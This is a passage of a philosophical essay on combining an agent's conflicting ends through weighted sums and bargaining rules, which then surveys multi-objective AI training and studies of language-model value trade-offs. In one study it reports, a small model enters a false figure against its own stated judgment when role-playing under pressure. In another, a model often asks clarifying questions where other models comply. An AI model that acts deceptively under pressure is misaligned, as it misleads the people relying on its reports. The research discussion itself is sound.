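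One reply is that two ends that rank every option and every lottery in the same way are really one end, so the agent should list it only once. This handles exact duplicates, but if merging them is part of the aggregation rule, it conflicts with Peitler and Schlag's theorems, which cover identical preferences and count each of them separately. (Dhillon and Mertens's theorem leaves open how to treat identical preferences.) The agent could instead merge duplicates before applying the rule, but then tiny differences between ends can have large effects. Suppose the agent has separate ends for the burials and the pottery, and their utilities are the same for every option except that b has 0.5 for the burials and 0.501 for the pottery. The agent doesn't merge the two ends because they aren't exact duplicates, so w is about 1/3 instead of 1/2, and the agent seals the site. One of Brandl's axioms,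 that the overall ranking should depend continuously on the individual preferences, is meant to exclude such jumps.

An agent could instead group related ends and give each group the same weight, but it would then have to decide which groups are genuine. Muñoz compares this with the debate in metaphysics about when several objects make up a further object. If every combination of smaller dimensions forms a larger one, some of the larger ones will be spurious, such as a combined concern for pottery and what people ate. If no combination does, we seem to miss genuine ones. If only some do, we need to know why those do and others don't.

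The agent's psychology might settle how many ends to count. If its concern for the burials can grow or fade while its concern for the pottery stays the same, there is a case for counting two. The rule can then be applied, but the weights depend on how the agent's motives happen to be organised. Another agent could have a single concern for everything in the ground, agree with the first about how well each option preserves the site, and be just as rational. Under relative utilitarianism, the first agent should leave the site sealed and the second should begin the larger dig.

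## Settling the conflict by a bargaining rule

Adding up the utilities of different ends requires a common scale, but people can bargain without one. A buyer and a seller can agree on the price of a car without knowing whether one wants the car more than the other wants the money. Bargaining theory models agreements like this, and some philosophers have applied it to conflicts within one person. In the case of the buried site, we can suppose that each of the agent's ends has a representative who cares about nothing else. One wants discovery and the other preservation, and they can agree on any of the four options or on a lottery over them.

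The model also needs a *disagreement point*, which gives the utility each party would get if the talks failed. Suppose for now that if the representatives can't agree, the flood from the proof of Harsanyi's theorem will destroy the site. Both ends then have a utility of 0, so the disagreement point is (0, 0).

### The largest product of gains

The best-known bargaining rule, from the mathematician John Nash, picks the deal with the largest product of the two sides' utility gains. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash 1950) illustrates it with two people, Bill and Jack, who can swap possessions but have no money. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and gets a pen, a toy and a knife. The swap raises Bill's utility by 12 and Jack's by 5. The product of these gains is 60, and no other swap has a larger product. The units of the two utility functions are arbitrary, so these figures don't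 show that Bill got the better deal.

Nash derived this rule from four conditions on a fair bargain:

- *Pareto optimality*: no available agreement would be better for both parties.
- *Symmetry*: if the two parties' situations are mirror images, they end up with equal utility.
- *Scale invariance*: changing the unit or zero of either party's utility function doesn't change the agreement.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: if some options become unavailable but the agreed one does not, the agreement stays the same.

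(Arrow's condition of the same name is different. It concerns changes in people's preferences about options off the menu, while Nash's concerns changes in the menu itself.)

Under Nash's rule, the best agreement at the site is a lottery between the larger partial dig (b) and the smaller one (c). If the probability of c is x, expected discovery is 0.8 − 0.2x and expected preservation is 0.5 + 0.18x. Their product is largest when x is about 0.61. The lottery has expected utilities of about 0.678 for discovery and 0.61 for preservation, with a product of 0.413, compared with 0.408 for c and 0.4 for b.

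Nash's proof that the four conditions lead to this rule is short, and we can follow it with the same numbers:

1. By scale invariance, we can divide all the discovery utilities by 0.678 and all the preservation utilities by 0.61. The lottery is now at (1, 1).
2. On the new scales, the two utilities of b add up to 2, and so do those of c. Full excavation (a) has a total of about 1.48, and leaving the site sealed (d) about 1.64. No total could exceed 2. If one did, mixing a little of that option into the lottery would raise the product above 1, but we chose the lottery because it had the largest product.
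3. Imagine a much larger menu in the shape of a square, with one side along the line where the two utilities add up to 2. The square is symmetrical between the parties, so by symmetry and Pareto optimality they would agree on (1, 1).
4. The real menu fits inside the square and includes (1, 1). By independence of irrelevant alternatives, removing everything else in the square makes no difference, so the representatives agree on the lottery.

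This avoids the problem of choosing units. Measuring discovery from 0 to 10 multiplies every product by 10, so the lottery still has the highest product. The same change led an agent that added the utilities to dig up the whole site.

### What Kalai and Smorodinsky changed

Under Nash's rule, making an option better for preservation can reduce expected preservation. Suppose a gentler technique raises the preservation utility of b from 0.5 to 0.57. At any given level of discovery, the agent can now preserve at least as much as before. But Nash's solution is now b for certain, so expected preservation falls from 0.61 to 0.57.

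*Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) replaces independence of irrelevant alternatives with *monotonicity* and also arrives at a unique rule. Monotonicity means that if the menu expands so that one party can get more at each level of the other's utility, while the other's range of utilities stays the same, the first party must not end up worse off. *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions* explains that no rule that meets the other standard conditions can satisfy both independence and monotonicity.

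The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule uses each party's *ideal*, the most it could get from any agreement that leaves nobody worse off than at the disagreement point. The rule gives each party the same fraction of the distance from the disagreement point to its ideal, and makes that fraction as large as possible. With the disagreement point at (0, 0), both ideals are 1, so the two expected utilities must be equal. They are equal when the lottery gives c a probability of about 79%, and each is then 0.642. With the gentler technique, both would rise to 0.652.

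The rule has its own oddity, because an option the representatives would never agree to can still affect the agreement. Full excavation is such an option. If the authorities forbid it, the ideal for discovery falls to 0.8, and the agreement becomes a lottery with a 93% chance of c and a 7% chance of d, which weakens the case for discovery. That might be reasonable in a negotiation, since people's demands often depend on the best they could have hoped for.

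Monotonicity also seems better suited to people than to ends. Someone who loses out because of an improvement has grounds for complaint, but an agent that maximises a weighted sum can violate monotonicity without making any mistake. With a weight of 0.45 on discovery, it would choose c originally and b with the gentler technique. Preservation falls from 0.68 to 0.57, but b has the higher weighted sum.

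### Unequal bargaining power

Nash described symmetry as an assumption that the parties have equal bargaining skill. An agent's ends have no bargaining skill, so symmetry needs some other justification here, and the doubts about anonymity apply to it too. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* reports what happens without it. The remaining axioms allow any rule that raises each party's gain to a fixed positive power before multiplying, where the powers add up to 1. From the disagreement point (0, 0), different powers lead to very different agreements:

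| Power on discovery | Power on preservation | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0.84 | 50% c, 50% d |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | c |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 39% b, 61% c |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | b |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 50% a, 50% b |

The powers therefore act like the weights in a weighted sum, and the other axioms leave them equally undetermined. In a negotiation between people, the facts may help to set them. Economists have modelled haggling as a game in which two people take turns to make offers, with a small chance each time that the talks break down. As that chance approaches zero, the agreement approaches Nash's solution. If one person is more impatient, that person has less bargaining power. But patience isn't a property of a single agent's wishes, such as the wish to preserve a site and the wish to learn from it, so it can't help to set their powers.

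The result can also still depend on how the ends are counted. Listing preservation twice under Nash's symmetrical rule has the same effect as giving discovery a power of 1/3, and it changes the agreement from the lottery to c for certain. Exact duplicates make no difference to the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, because both copies always get the same fraction of their ideal. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* treats this as a defect. When three players divide a surplus and two of them want the same thing, the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives the pair only half of it, while Nash's rule gives them two thirds. This is a good objection if the players are people, but ignoring duplicates seems to be an advantage when the players are the ends of one agent.

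### Where the bargaining starts

A weighted sum needs units for the ends but no particular zero. Nash's bargaining rule multiplies the gains, so the choice of units doesn't affect the result, but the point from which gains are measured does. When people bargain, that point can be what each would get by walking away. An agent can't walk away from one of its own ends, so its starting point has to be set some other way.

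Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) faced the same difficulty in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, where they applied Nash's rule to a person who is unsure which moral theory is right. They treated the theories as the bargaining parties, but noted that this is only a metaphor and that there is no obvious fact about what would happen if the theories failed to agree. They considered several disagreement points, including the *anti-utopia point*, which gives each theory the lowest utility available to it and is (0, 0) at the site. Another is the *random-dictator point*, which represents a lottery that gives one theory its favourite option, with each theory's chance of winning equal to the person's credence in it. With equal chances at the site, this is a coin toss between a and d, worth 0.5 to each end.

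The table gives the probability of c under each rule. The rest of the probability goes to b.

| Disagreement point | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 61% | 79% |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 75% | 70% |

The disagreement point affects the Kalai-Smorodinsky result through the ideals. With the disagreement point at (0.5, 0.5), discovery can't exceed 0.8 unless preservation falls below 0.5. Preservation can reach about 0.733, with a lottery that gives c a 5/6 chance and d a 1/6 chance. A 70% chance of c takes each end about 54% of the way to its ideal. These figures use Peitler and Schlag's definition of the ideals. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* defines them over all options, including those a party would reject, which makes the probability of c 79% from either starting point. An agent that gives the 0-to-1 utilities equal weight chooses b outright.

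Other disagreement points have larger effects. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also mention the outcome of doing nothing. At the site, doing nothing leaves the ground sealed, which is the best option for preservation, so its representative has no reason to agree to anything else. If instead a builder would carry out a hurried salvage dig unless the agent decided, the disagreement point might be 0.5 for discovery and 0.1 for preservation. Nash's rule would then choose b with certainty. These defaults describe the agent's circumstances, and it isn't clear why they should determine how much it cares about each end.

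Even the anti-utopia point can depend on options that nobody would choose. If the agent could also sell the records of earlier digs (option z, worth −1 for discovery), the anti-utopia point would move to (−1, 0). Every other option would then look like a large gain for discovery, and Nash's rule would select a lottery with a 73% chance of c and a 27% chance of d. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest taking the lowest utilities only from Pareto-optimal options, which excludes z. They point out that normalization methods can make the same change, so bargaining has no real advantage here.

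### Bargaining between moral theories

The idea of letting moral theories negotiate grew out of a proposal that a morally uncertain person should imagine a parliament of delegates representing the theories. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord 2021) developed that analogy. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt left voting aside and worked out what a precise bargaining rule would recommend. Their version of Nash's rule uses the person's credences as the bargaining powers. Counting the same theory twice then makes no difference, because the two copies split its credence and their powers add up to the original power. This reasoning doesn't carry over to an agent's ends, which have no credences to split.

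Their most serious objection concerns how many decisions the parties should bargain over at once. Jenny must either kill one person or let two die. She must also give a million dollars either to help homeless people or to reduce the risk of human extinction. She is evenly divided between two theories. Total utilitarianism slightly favours killing the one, and greatly favours the work on extinction. Common-sense morality slightly favours helping the homeless, and is strongly against killing. The utilities are as follows:

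| Jenny's choices | Utilitarianism | Common sense |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help the homeless | −10 | 10 |

If the theories bargain over each decision separately, starting from the anti-utopia point, Jenny should toss a fair coin both times. In general, when there are only two options and the theories disagree about them, Nash's rule selects each theory's preferred option with a probability equal to the credence in that theory. Applied to one decision at a time, the rule can't take into account how much more one decision matters, because that requires comparing it with the other. Two coin tosses have an expected utility of 0 on each theory. If the theories bargain over both decisions together, the solution is for Jenny to let the two die and fund the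 work on extinction, which has a utility of 9 on each theory.

An agent with fixed weights avoids this loss even if it considers each decision separately. If it gives these utilities equal weight, it will choose both to work on extinction and to let the two die, because each option gains 19 on one theory and loses 1 on the other. A bargainer can avoid such losses in general only by negotiating over a complete plan for the rest of its life, which is impractical. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think any smaller set of decisions would be arbitrary.

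Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also examined an apparent strength of bargaining. Many people who are unsure whether to give to poverty relief or animal welfare are inclined to divide their money. If the benefits are proportional to the amount given, maximising expected value never favours a split over both of the undivided gifts, but Nash's rule can. However, Nash's rule ranks a split exactly equal to a lottery for the whole sum in which each charity's chance equals its share. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to divide their money would be equally content with the lottery. In the 2019 draft they tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of maximising expected value. In the published 2024 paper they were slightly more favourable, judging it neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior.

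Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, defended bargaining with a different disagreement point. They pictured a market in which each theory's representative owns a share of the person's money in proportion to the person's credence in that theory. If the representatives don't agree, each spends its own share. In one of their cases, Jane has equal credence in a theory that favours creating happy people and one that condemns creating anyone. Without an agreement, one representative would spend its half on fertility treatment and the other on contraception, and the effects would cancel out. Malaria nets have some value on both theories. If spending everything on nets is worth 3 on each theory and the disagreement point is worth 0, the representatives do better to pool their money and buy nets, which is also Nash's solution.

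When the options can't be divided, Kaczmarek and colleagues instead give each representative a lottery ticket, with a chance of deciding what the person does. This amounts to starting from the random-dictator point, so at the site Nash's rule would give c a 75% chance. Some people dislike leaving a serious choice to luck. One of the three authors finds it plausible to randomise over pushing a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two others, while another finds this wildly unattractive. Kaczmarek and colleagues therefore offer a second version, in which the person does whatever the bargained lottery makes most likely. At the site, the person would then choose c for certain, from either starting point in the table and under either rule.

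Their reply to Jenny's problem is that people should bargain over whatever plans they can decide on now. Jenny can easily decide on a combination of two actions, so the theories should bargain over both together, but she can't settle her whole life in advance. This principle gives a natural answer in Jenny's case and seems less arbitrary than choosing a package ad hoc. It also makes the outcome depend on how far ahead an agent can plan. Two agents with the same ends and starting point could act differently because one can bargain over ten decisions at once and the other over only two.

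### Bargained lotteries and a single goal

Peitler and Schlag prefer their own normalized sums to bargaining because neither Nash's rule nor the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule always selects what is best according to a ranking that satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory. Suppose that a and d are the only options at the site and the disagreement point is (0, 0). Both rules then select a coin toss between a and d over either option on its own. If this choice expressed a preference, the toss would have to be better than both a and d. But by the independence axiom, the toss is better than a only if d is better than a, and better than d only if a is better than d, so it cannot be better than both.

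The same thing happens with the full menu. When the weight on discovery, w, is about 0.474, b and c both have an overall utility of about 0.642, and so does every lottery between them. An agent maximising this sum has no reason to prefer the bargained lottery to either dig. With any other w, at least one of the four options is strictly better than the lottery. Breaking the tie in favour of the lottery wouldn't reproduce the agent's choices from other menus. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between a and d must be indifferent between them, so w must be 0.5, and with that w it would choose b from the full menu.

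One reason to blame the bargaining rules is that they seem to give the agent reason to reject the result of its own lottery. Suppose the lottery selects b. If the agent preferred the lottery to b beforehand, and nothing about the site has changed, it seems to have reason to draw again. It would have the same reason if the lottery selected c, so it might never start digging. A parent with one ticket and two children can toss a coin and then refuse to toss it again, because both children have had a fair chance. But discovery and preservation aren't owed a chance, and neither end gives the agent a reason to value having held a lottery.

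Alternatively, the demand for a single goal may be too strict. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that Nash's rule selects an option and doesn't strictly supply a ranking, and they don't count its violation of independence as an objection in itself. If Thornley and Petersen are right that coherence permits gaps in an agent's preferences, an agent could have no preference between b and c and use the lottery just to get on with the work. It need not think the lottery is *better* than either dig, so it has no reason to draw again. Its procedure can still waste opportunities, as Jenny's separate coin tosses do.

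The objections therefore seem stronger against bargaining over every decision separately than against bargaining once over a complete policy. As Stiennon's exchange with Dai brought out, an agent that bargained once could adopt weights that fit the agreed policy. It would then have a single final goal, but that goal would still depend on where the bargaining started. If the site were its only decision, the policy chosen by Nash's rule would fit a weight on discovery of about 0.474 when bargaining started from either (0, 0) or (0.5, 0.5). With the salvage dig as the default, the policy would fit any weight from about 0.474 to about 0.714. With the sealed site as the default, it would fit only weights of about 0.348 or less.

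## How AI systems with several objectives get their trade-offs

Existing AI systems settle conflicts between objectives by weighting them. If capable systems arrived at the same weights however people built them, that would be some evidence that intelligence makes particular goals more likely. In practice, a designer chooses the weights in some systems, and training produces them in others.

### Turning several rewards into one

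In *reinforcement learning*, a system tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and learns a policy that earns as much total reward as it can. In the multi-objective version, each objective has its own reward. A robot excavating the buried site might get one reward for what it finds and another for what it leaves intact. The simplest way to train the robot is to have it maximise a weighted sum of the rewards, so the weights the designer chooses determine how much of the site it digs up.

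Other methods look for all the Pareto-optimal policies, or the best policy for every possible weighting, and leave a person to pick one afterward. Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman point out in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* that these methods find the efficient trade-offs but don't address which one to deploy. Pitis (2023) complains in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* that researchers often combine objectives ad hoc and without a clear justification. A better learning algorithm doesn't help justify the choice, because it only finds better policies for whatever weights the designer chose.

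### Voting between moral theories

Ecoffet and Lehman looked for a way to combine moral theories whose rewards have no common scale. The designer gives each theory a credence, based on the designer's own beliefs or on a survey of the people affected, and each theory's influence should be proportional to its credence.

They tried two methods. In *Nash voting*, each theory has a simulated representative with a fixed budget of votes, which it can spend for or against actions at each step. The system multiplies each representative's votes by the credence in its theory and takes the action with the highest total. (The name refers to Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own strategy, not to Nash's bargaining solution.) In *variance voting*, the system works out how valuable each action is on each theory, applies variance normalization, and adds up the results weighted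 by the credences, which leaves no room for tactics.

The test environments were small grid worlds based on the trolley problem. In the classic version, a runaway trolley will hit some number of people unless the agent flips a switch that diverts it towards one person. Under utilitarianism, all harms count equally, so the agent should flip the switch whenever there is more than one person on the main track. Under the simple deontological theory in the experiment, only harms that the agent causes count, so the agent should do nothing. With Nash voting, the theory with the higher credence always won, however many people were in danger, because each representative spent its whole budget. When the agent faced two dilemmas in a row without knowing the stakes of the second, the representatives saved votes if the stakes of the first were low. Variance voting took the number of people into account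 even in a single dilemma, because Ecoffet and Lehman averaged the variance over all the situations the system met. A dilemma with higher stakes could therefore count for more.

A second environment tested whether the voting methods would choose a compromise. The agent could push a large man in front of the trolley, flip a switch that would harm two people, or do nothing. Utilitarianism favours pushing the man, since that harms only one person, while deontology treats pushing him as four times as bad as flipping the switch and favours doing nothing. When many people are on the track, flipping the switch is a natural compromise. Nash voting almost never selected it, but variance voting did when the credences in the two theories were fairly close.

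Variance voting did worse when Ecoffet and Lehman gave the agent a way to trigger a doomsday event. Doomsday is bad under both theories and the agent never chose it, but adding the option often changed the decision from flipping the switch to doing nothing, much as adding the sale of old records (option z) changed the choice at the site. Nash voting did not have this problem. A simplified calculation for one dilemma shows how large the effect can be. With ten people on the track, flipping the switch is worth −1 under utilitarianism and doing nothing is worth −10, while under deontology the values are −1 and 0. The gap is two standard deviations under each theory, so the two options tie if the agent has equal credence in both theories. Doomsday is worth −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology. Adding it raises the standard deviation from 4.5 to about 139 under utilitarianism, but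 only from 0.5 to about 4.5 under deontology. The original gap is then 0.06 standard deviations under utilitarianism and 0.22 under deontology, so the agent does nothing unless its credence in utilitarianism is above about 77%.

Ecoffet and Lehman didn't conclude that either method was best. They expect a range of reasonable methods with different drawbacks, and think the right choice may depend on the theories and the setting. They also trained one system on many different credences, so its designer can change them later without retraining. The system can use the same learned skills to act on very different moral priorities, much as the orthogonality thesis would lead us to expect, though they showed this only in a tiny artificial world.

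### Weights that have to change over time

Even when people have agreed on weights, keeping them fixed can be a mistake. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) imagined a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each of them gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about the colour, but Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each expects 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 27, so both prefer this policy.

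A robot with fixed weights can't follow a policy that gives Alice the whole cake in some cases and Bob the whole cake in others. Let r be the weight on Alice's utility and 1 − r the weight on Bob's. Giving Alice everything scores 30r, giving Bob everything scores 30(1 − r), and cutting the cake in half scores 20. The robot will give everything to Alice only if r is at least 2/3, and everything to Bob only if r is at most 1/3, so no single value of r allows both.

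Critch and Russell proved that the weights should instead shift towards whoever predicted the robot's observations better. The robot multiplies each person's starting weight by the probability that person assigned to what the robot has seen. If the weights start out equal and the cake is red, the ratio becomes nine to one in Alice's favour, and she gets the whole cake. But the theorem doesn't determine the starting weights. If Alice starts with a weight of 0.9, she gets the whole cake when it is red and half of it when it is green, and this policy is also Pareto optimal.

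Pitis objected to a later construction of this kind by Desai and colleagues, because it gives a poor result for the group when the agent knows more than the people it serves. In the cake example, one person always gets 30 and the other gets nothing, although cutting the cake in half would have given them a total of 40. Pitis suggests trying to reconcile people's beliefs first. The difficulty doesn't arise for a single agent that has one set of beliefs for all its objectives. If everyone has the same beliefs, Critch and Russell's result reduces to Harsanyi's fixed weights.

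Pitis's own theorem applies to single agents as well. Suppose an agent values both work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5 if it happens today, and its value halves with each day of delay. A day of work is worth 0.3 today and loses only 10% of its value with each day of delay. Adding these up gives:

| Plan | Total value today |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work every day | 3.20 |
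| Play today and tomorrow, then work every day | 3.18 |

The agent therefore plays today and intends to start work tomorrow. But if it repeats the calculation tomorrow, it will again decide to play for one more day. It ends up playing every day, which is the worst of the four plans.

Pitis assumed that the agent's overall preferences satisfy the expected-utility axioms, that the agent is indifferent between two prospects whenever all its objectives are, and that its preferences today about tomorrow's actions match those it will have tomorrow. If objectives can discount the future at different rates, no reward that depends only on the current situation and action can represent preferences that meet all three assumptions. The proof uses choices that make no difference to one objective. Suppose an agent has two objectives, work and play, with different discount rates. If a choice affects only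 play, the agent must discount at the rate for play, and if it affects only work, at the rate for work, so no single overall rate can match both.

One extra parameter for each objective is enough to avoid the problem, because it lets the agent take account of the past. Under the original plan, tomorrow's play counts for 50% as much as today's, and tomorrow's work counts for 90% as much as today's, so by tomorrow the weight on play relative to work should have fallen to about 56% of its original value. With this weight, another day of play followed by work is worth 2.98, compared with 3.00 for starting work immediately, so the agent starts work.

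The right weights now depend on when the agent made its plan. For example, an agent that started yesterday will work today, but one with the same goals that starts today will play. Pitis also proposed a way of discounting that gives up some consistency over time for fairness between generations, which gives designers another choice. Ecoffet and Lehman avoided the issue by using short tasks with no discounting.

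### Whether capable language models agree

A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, has no setting for how much weight it gives honesty or kindness. Its developer trains it to predict text from a very large collection (*pretraining*), then to behave as an assistant (*post-training*). Some developers also write a constitution or specification for the model. *Constitutional Value Potentials* (Che and Wu, 2026) describes such documents as setting out how to trade off values like helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. To find out which trade-offs a model actually makes, researchers have to give it cases where values conflict and record its choices.

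In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and asked which they would prefer. The outcomes included receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers used the answers to estimate each model's utility for each outcome. A single utility function predicted choices better for more capable models, and the largest models had cyclical preferences in fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes. The more capable models also had more similar utilities. Mazeika and colleagues suggest this is because developers train them on overlapping data.

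Some of the priorities were strange. Mazeika and colleagues estimated how GPT-4o's utility grows with the number of lives saved, and calculated from this that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It's hard to think of a requirement of rationality that would produce this ratio, but a quirk of the training data easily could.

Part of the convergence may also arise because weaker models answered less consistently, and random answers make any two models look less alike. But this doesn't fit all the evidence. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then begin the one they chose. Stronger models tended to resemble other stronger models, and weaker models other weaker ones, which wouldn't happen if the weaker models were answering at random. Wang and colleagues think that developers may have trained the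 two groups differently, or that some preferences emerge as models become more capable.

The models in this experiment had fairly similar rankings of which kinds of question to answer, with a median correlation of about 0.79 (1 would mean identical rankings, and 0 no relationship). Their rankings of professional tasks from different industries were less similar, with correlations mostly around 0.5 to 0.6, and close to zero or slightly negative for several pairs of models.

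Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) found much closer agreement between models in *Knowing But Not Doing*. They turned 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit into 15,000 multiple-choice questions, in which each answer expressed a different value, such as security, achievement or benevolence. They then counted how often each of ten models, five American and five Chinese, chose each of ten values. The correlation was at least 0.99 for every pair of models, whereas among 47 people it ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

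These figures exaggerate the contrast. Each person answered only about 107 questions, so chance affected people's results far more than the models'. Each model's profile is just ten averages, so two models' profiles could match even if the models chose security in completely different dilemmas. People's average profile also had a correlation of 0.99 with the models', so the agreement may largely show that some values lead to better advice in everyday situations.

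Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, used language models to write more than 300,000 requests in which two values conflict. They scored the replies of 12 leading models from 0 to 6 according to how far they favoured each value. At least one of the 66 possible pairs of models disagreed significantly in over 220,000 cases. That standard is easy to meet with so many pairs, but in over 70,000 cases the disagreement extended across most of the models. Claude models put more emphasis on ethical responsibility, Gemini on emotional depth, and OpenAI's models on efficiency.

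The requests were meant to be difficult, and many came from imaginary users who already strongly favoured one of the values, so disagreement is probably much rarer in ordinary use. Even so, models of broadly similar ability often made different trade-offs. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) found another large difference using 100 requests that involved conflicts of values. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied fully with all 100 and GPT-5 with 93, but Claude Opus 4.7 complied fully with only 35. In 60 cases Opus asked a clarifying question, which leaves the user to settle the conflict.

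Whether capable models agree therefore depends on what we compare. Their average priorities can be almost identical while their decisions in hard cases differ.

### Whether these priorities amount to goals

A model's priorities also depend on how it is questioned. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, gave ten models a standard questionnaire about values and 1,440 questions about concrete conflicts. Compared with the questionnaire, the concrete conflicts raised the relative priority of benevolence and tradition in all ten models and lowered that of power and conformity in nine. When the researchers asked a model to argue for one side, for example as a security official or a civil-rights activist, its priorities nearly always moved towards that side. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) likewise reports that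 a model's preferences between countries change with the setting in which people use it. Since the same model can weigh values differently in different roles, it may be a mistake to look for its weights apart from any role.

The measured utilities may also not be goals. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, estimated utilities for seven models, and these correctly predicted 94.4% of further choices. They then asked the models to write essays, translations and other texts for an imaginary competition, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text won. Judges preferred the texts written for highly ranked outcomes only 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. The models could do better work, since texts written after a direct appeal to make an effort won 76.8% of the time.

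An agent pursuing the outcomes it ranked highly should have tried harder to bring them about. The models may not have believed in the sponsor, but it still seems too early to treat their utilities as final goals in Bostrom's sense. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) also reports that models observably fall short of maximising expected utility, so no fixed set of weights will describe all their choices.

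### What training changes

Experiments that change one part of a model's training give the best evidence about where its trade-offs come from. Reblitz-Richardson (*Principled Under Pressure*, 2026) asked models what a person in a dilemma ought to do, and separately put the models in that person's position. In one scenario, a hospital administrator can save three jobs, including their own, by reporting a false waiting time. OLMo-3, a small model, answered that reporting the true time was right, but it entered the false one in 20 of 32 trials when put in the administrator's position.

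Reblitz-Richardson also compared two models built on the same pretrained Llama 3.1. The model post-trained by Meta acted against its own judgment more often under pressure, while the one post-trained by the research institute Ai2 showed no detectable effect of this kind. Since the pretraining was the same, the difference must have come from post-training. The models are small, and the experiment measures whether they act on their judgments, not how they weigh every value. But it shows that developers can change how a model handles a conflict without starting from a different base model.

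More direct interventions work too. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated assembly of citizens, which reduced its political bias, including in situations outside its training. Che and Wu altered a small model's internal activity while it ran, which shifted its trade-offs in the intended direction for all eight pairs of values they tested.

A written specification leaves many trade-offs open, much as Harsanyi's theorem does. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues found strong disagreement among five OpenAI models with the same published specification in tens of thousands of the cases they collected. Some of the specification's principles conflicted. For example, assuming that a user has good intentions could favour answering a risky question, while a safety rule favoured refusing. Even the three models that checked answers against the specification agreed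 with one another only about 70% of the time. When the specification doesn't settle a case, other features of a model's training must determine the response.

Agreement between language models is weak evidence for a single rational set of weights, because the models learn from much of the same text and their developers want similar things from them. It would be good evidence if they had reached it from very different starting points. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found that most leading models were closest to the same human value profile, an extreme one outside the normal human range, and attributed this to signals that amplify socially approved values. Models could converge for this reason even if rationality allowed any set of weights.

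Disagreement between AI models over how to weigh values is weak evidence that rationality leaves the weights open, because companies choose different training methods and want their products to have different characters. Someone who believes in a single correct rule could accept all these differences and say that at most one of the models weighs its values correctly, just as at most one of two calculators is right when they give different answers to the same sum.

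Experiments that change a model's priorities but leave its abilities intact are more relevant to Bostrom's thesis, which is about intelligence rather than rationality. If models that weight their objectives very differently were equally good at prediction and planning, that would support the possibility reading of the thesis for systems of this kind.

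## Whether an undetermined rule makes the final goal arbitrary

Even if reason requires one particular aggregation rule, that rule only determines how an agent's final goal depends on its ends. It leaves open which ends the agent has, just as a tax code can specify exactly how much tax is due on every income without determining anyone's income. A unique rule therefore would not by itself imply that intelligent agents will tend towards a single final goal, or even a small family of goals.

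### If reason allows only one rule

A short proof makes this precise using only the Pareto condition, which both sides accept. The proof doesn't seem to appear in the literature on orthogonality. It starts with any coherent final goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and an agent whose every end ranks outcomes and lotteries exactly as that goal does.

1. If the goal puts x above y, then every end puts x above y. By the Pareto condition, the agent's overall ranking does too.
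2. If the goal ranks x and y equally, then every end ranks them equally. By the version of the Pareto condition in Harsanyi's theorem, so does the overall ranking.
3. The overall ranking is therefore identical to the goal we started with.

The proof works for relative utilitarianism, variance normalization and any other rule that satisfies the condition. So whichever rule is correct, every coherent goal results from some set of ends.

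One might object that the agent in the proof has no conflict to resolve. But conflicting ends can produce a paperclip maximiser too. Suppose an agent has two ends and must choose between four production plans for a factory:

| Paperclips made | First end | Second end | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 50 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two ends rank 40 and 50 paperclips differently, and neither values the plans in proportion to the number of paperclips. Yet relative utilitarianism gives the ends equal weight, and the agent then values each plan in proportion to its number of paperclips. Variance normalization has the same result, because the two columns of utilities have the same variance. Under relative utilitarianism, we can construct a similar pair of ends for any goal that has a best outcome, a worst outcome and an outcome in between.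 We give both ends the goal's own utilities, then raise the utility of the intermediate outcome slightly for one end and lower it equally for the other. The ends will rank that outcome differently against some lotteries, but the differences cancel in the sum.

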